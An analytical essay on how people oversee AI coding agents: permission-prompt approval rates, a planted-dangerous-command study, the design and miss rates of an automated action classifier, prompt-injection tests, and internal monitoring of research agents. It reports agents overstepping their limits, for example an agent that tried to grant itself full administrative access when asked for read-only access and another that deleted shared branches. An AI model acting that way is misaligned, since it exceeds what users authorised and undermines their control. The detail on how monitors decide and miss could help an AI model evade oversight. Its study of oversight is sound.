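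Standing permissions are better evidence that users did not want to be asked. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

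A standing permission can be sensible, for example when the agent is working on a disposable copy of a project. But a user who allows all Python commands because the current script is harmless has also approved scripts that haven't been written yet.

Independent studies also find that people often approve without reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of seven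 types of action. These findings are self-reported, but few people have a reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

Reading prompts more carefully would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions had run with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some had both problems. One prompt was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file, so a user cannot tell from the command what she is approving. Incident reports leave out the occasions when a prompt prevented harm, so they cannot show how often prompts fail.

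### A dangerous command among the ordinary ones

A planted mistake can test a coding agent's user, just as it could test Uber's reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused these commands 13.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of them.

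Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped the command. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers as a second safeguard after the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They should have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, which suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise.

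Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could plausibly explain the drop, as with the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start.

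The testers were also working in an environment built for the study. They had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably have assumed that nothing they approved would hurt anyone, so they may have read less carefully than they would on their own projects. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger, but the 13.6 percent figure may not apply to programmers at work.

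The check's 89 percent is only informative alongside how often it blocks harmless commands, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, in which the check blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

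A careful user may also be better than the check. Anthropic concedes that switching to it is arguably a step backward for someone who examines every action, and that it is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment compared the check with typical testers, so it supports automation for people who click through prompts, but not for a programmer who would catch 95 percent of dangerous commands.

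Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, since fewer interruptions make its product more attractive and let it run longer. It reports that teams using the automated check submit about 25 percent more code changes, but those teams chose to use it and may already have been more productive. It also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those with the check. Users had chosen their own mode in these sessions too, and an AI model graded the harm.

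Outside firms also tested the check, though Anthropic arranged this work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and the check's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with the check on, but only 0.09 percent succeeded without it, so most of the protection in that test came from the models. The independent studies support Anthropic's claim that people approve too readily, but they did not repeat the planted-command test.

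### Who holds the veto now

From August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in *auto mode*, in which the automated check replaces most permission prompts. Users who had chosen another default kept it unless they agreed to switch. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except those using a configuration for health data.

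The user can still return to manual approval with a keystroke, so she keeps her formal right to approve each command. But if she does nothing, a command that used to wait for her now runs unless the check blocks it.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| If the user does nothing | The command waits | The command runs unless the check blocks it |
| Who can stop a command | The user | The check, or the user if she interrupts in time |
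| Who sets the standard | The user, case by case | Anthropic, with changes by the user or her employer |

Anthropic describes how the check worked before it became the default. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, skipped it. Most other actions went to a *classifier*, an AI model that either allows or blocks each one. Its fast first stage gave a yes or no and leaned toward blocking. If that stage flagged an action, a slower second stage reasoned about the action before deciding. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent could not persuade it to approve an action.

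When the check blocks a command, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but the check blocked it.

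Anthropic writes the instructions for judging what a command would do and whether the user authorised it. Users can edit the lists of places to trust, actions to block and exceptions to allow. The original default list blocked more than 20 kinds of action, including deleting stored data in bulk and turning off security logs. An employer can set the default for its staff or turn auto mode off. Auto mode now limits the user too. It ignores her broadest standing permissions, such as the one for all Python commands, and to send secrets outside the company, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

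The user's own messages also set limits, because the classifier uses them to determine what she has authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete copies on a shared server. The check should block this, since she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated a vague request or an earlier approval as permission. By wording the task, the user sets an area of permitted action, similar to the agreed area within which Simon's employee accepted orders, and Anthropic's software interprets its limits.

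The check also blocks many harmless actions. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are dangerous. If the check blocks 89 percent of the dangerous ones and 0.4 percent of the rest, it blocks 89 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. After most false alarms, the agent only has to try again, but its second method may be worse, and the user may never have had a chance to approve the first. For example, the check at first trusted only the project's own code repository, so it might block an upload to the company's server because nobody had added that server to the trusted list. This is gatekeeping, but the user can undo it by editing the list.

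If the check referred those 489 blocked commands to the user, she would have a better reason to read them than under manual approval, because about 18 percent would be dangerous, compared with 0.1 percent of all the agent's actions. But 11 dangerous commands would still run without a prompt, and automation bias might lead her to assume that whatever the check allowed was safe.

### Approving plans and approving steps

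Users who approve 97 percent of single commands reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them. They may find plans easier to judge because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users know what they want. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

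Users may reject a sound plan because they want a smaller change or have thought of something else, and the agent can easily write another, so the 39 percent does not measure the share of bad plans they catch. Anthropic did not report testing users on plans with planted flaws. Users clearly exercise more choice over plans than over commands, but nobody has shown that they are equally good at finding mistakes in plans.

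Approving a plan also leaves a lot undecided. Suppose a programmer approves a plan to copy customer records to a new database and then delete the old one, but 2 percent of the records fail to copy. Deleting the old database would still fit the plan, even though it would now destroy the only copy of those records. A person who checks each step might notice this. But if the plan itself is mistaken, for example because another department still uses the old database, every command can follow the plan correctly and the result will still be wrong.

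*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a developer reviewing a command has to judge both what it will do and whether it fits the task. A good plan answers part of the second question in advance. She can also set limits that apply to every step. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* wrote rules such as never sending a tax form to anyone else, and software enforced them while an agent worked. Such a rule protects her without another prompt, but only if she anticipates the danger.

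Users already leave most of the steps to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions by Claude. This rose to 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do, and fell to about eight when the user made most of the decisions about how to do it.

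The 70 percent probably overstates users' control over plans, because a count of decisions does not show who wrote the options. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude most often stopped work to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of its stops. When the user picks one of these approaches, she makes the decision, but Claude has written the options. She can always type in a different approach, but she has to think of it herself. The count also treats choosing a file name and choosing a database as one decision each, as long as the model classifies both as meaningful.

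Experienced users approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt more often. In the same study, new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5 percent of *turns*, the stretches of work between one user message and the next, to interrupting 9 percent. Anthropic suggests that these users have switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

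Being able to interrupt the agent gives users a veto only while they are watching. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Even an attentive user can be too late, since a command may delete a folder in less than a second. Interrupting works better for correcting the agent's direction, and people most often interrupted Claude to supply technical context or corrections.

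### Who leads research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use agents like these to help build their next AI models, and both have published measures of how much of the research the agents do. Both draw on a 2026 paper from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* sorts the work of an AI company into more than 60 tasks in six categories, including deciding what to work on, building the software and analysing the results. Epoch AI also proposed a scale of automation from 0 to 5, and called its own ratings quite subjective.

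| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the task | Direct closely and combine the parts |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic applied this scale to its internal work records, including messages on Slack. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or 4 and none was at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

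At level 4, a person still makes the request and approves the result, although the word "leads" may suggest that Claude sets the direction of the research. Suppose a researcher asks why a new model's training became unstable. Claude considers five explanations, drops four and recommends a fix based on the fifth. This could count as level 4 even though the researcher chose the question. The rating would not show whether she would have preferred to pursue one of the four dropped explanations.

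It also would not show how carefully she approved the fix. If she accepts every recommendation unread, the work looks like level 4 but is close to level 5 in practice. The total of 26 percent does not show how much of the work Claude leads is deciding what to study, rather than writing code for a study somebody else chose.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people "still set our research priorities", judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. It also says the company has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

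OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories to see what its researchers use agents for, measuring the output in *tokens*, the word fragments that language models produce. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This fits OpenAI's statement, but a plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out. Suppose an agent writes 500 tokens proposing three experiments, and then 99,500 tokens of code for the one a researcher picks. Planning is only 0.5 percent of the agent's output, even though the agent proposed all the options the researcher chose from.

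OpenAI also found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so people still do more than assign the work and collect the result. But the total does not distinguish between interventions such as giving a new research direction and supplying a missing password. These figures also don't measure how often researchers' own ideas began as an agent's suggestion.

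At Anthropic, software also selects most of what people see when they check on the agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor screened every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. Each week, a second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 cases reached a person.

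Reviewers can act only on the 50 cases the software sends them, like the recruiter who saw 110 of 500 applications. Those 50 may well be the most serious, and nobody could read all 100,000. The low rate of blocking is as ambiguous as the users' 97 percent approval rate, and planted actions and a random sample of unflagged records would help clarify it too.

A laboratory could find out who generates its research options by asking some researchers to write down what they would try next before they read an agent's proposals. If the researchers often chose an agent's idea that they had not listed, the agents would be adding useful options. If they usually dropped their own best idea without comparing it with the agent's, they would be giving up control even though they still approved every project. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that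 Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees. The evaluators would need to see the proposals that never became projects to determine who generates the options.
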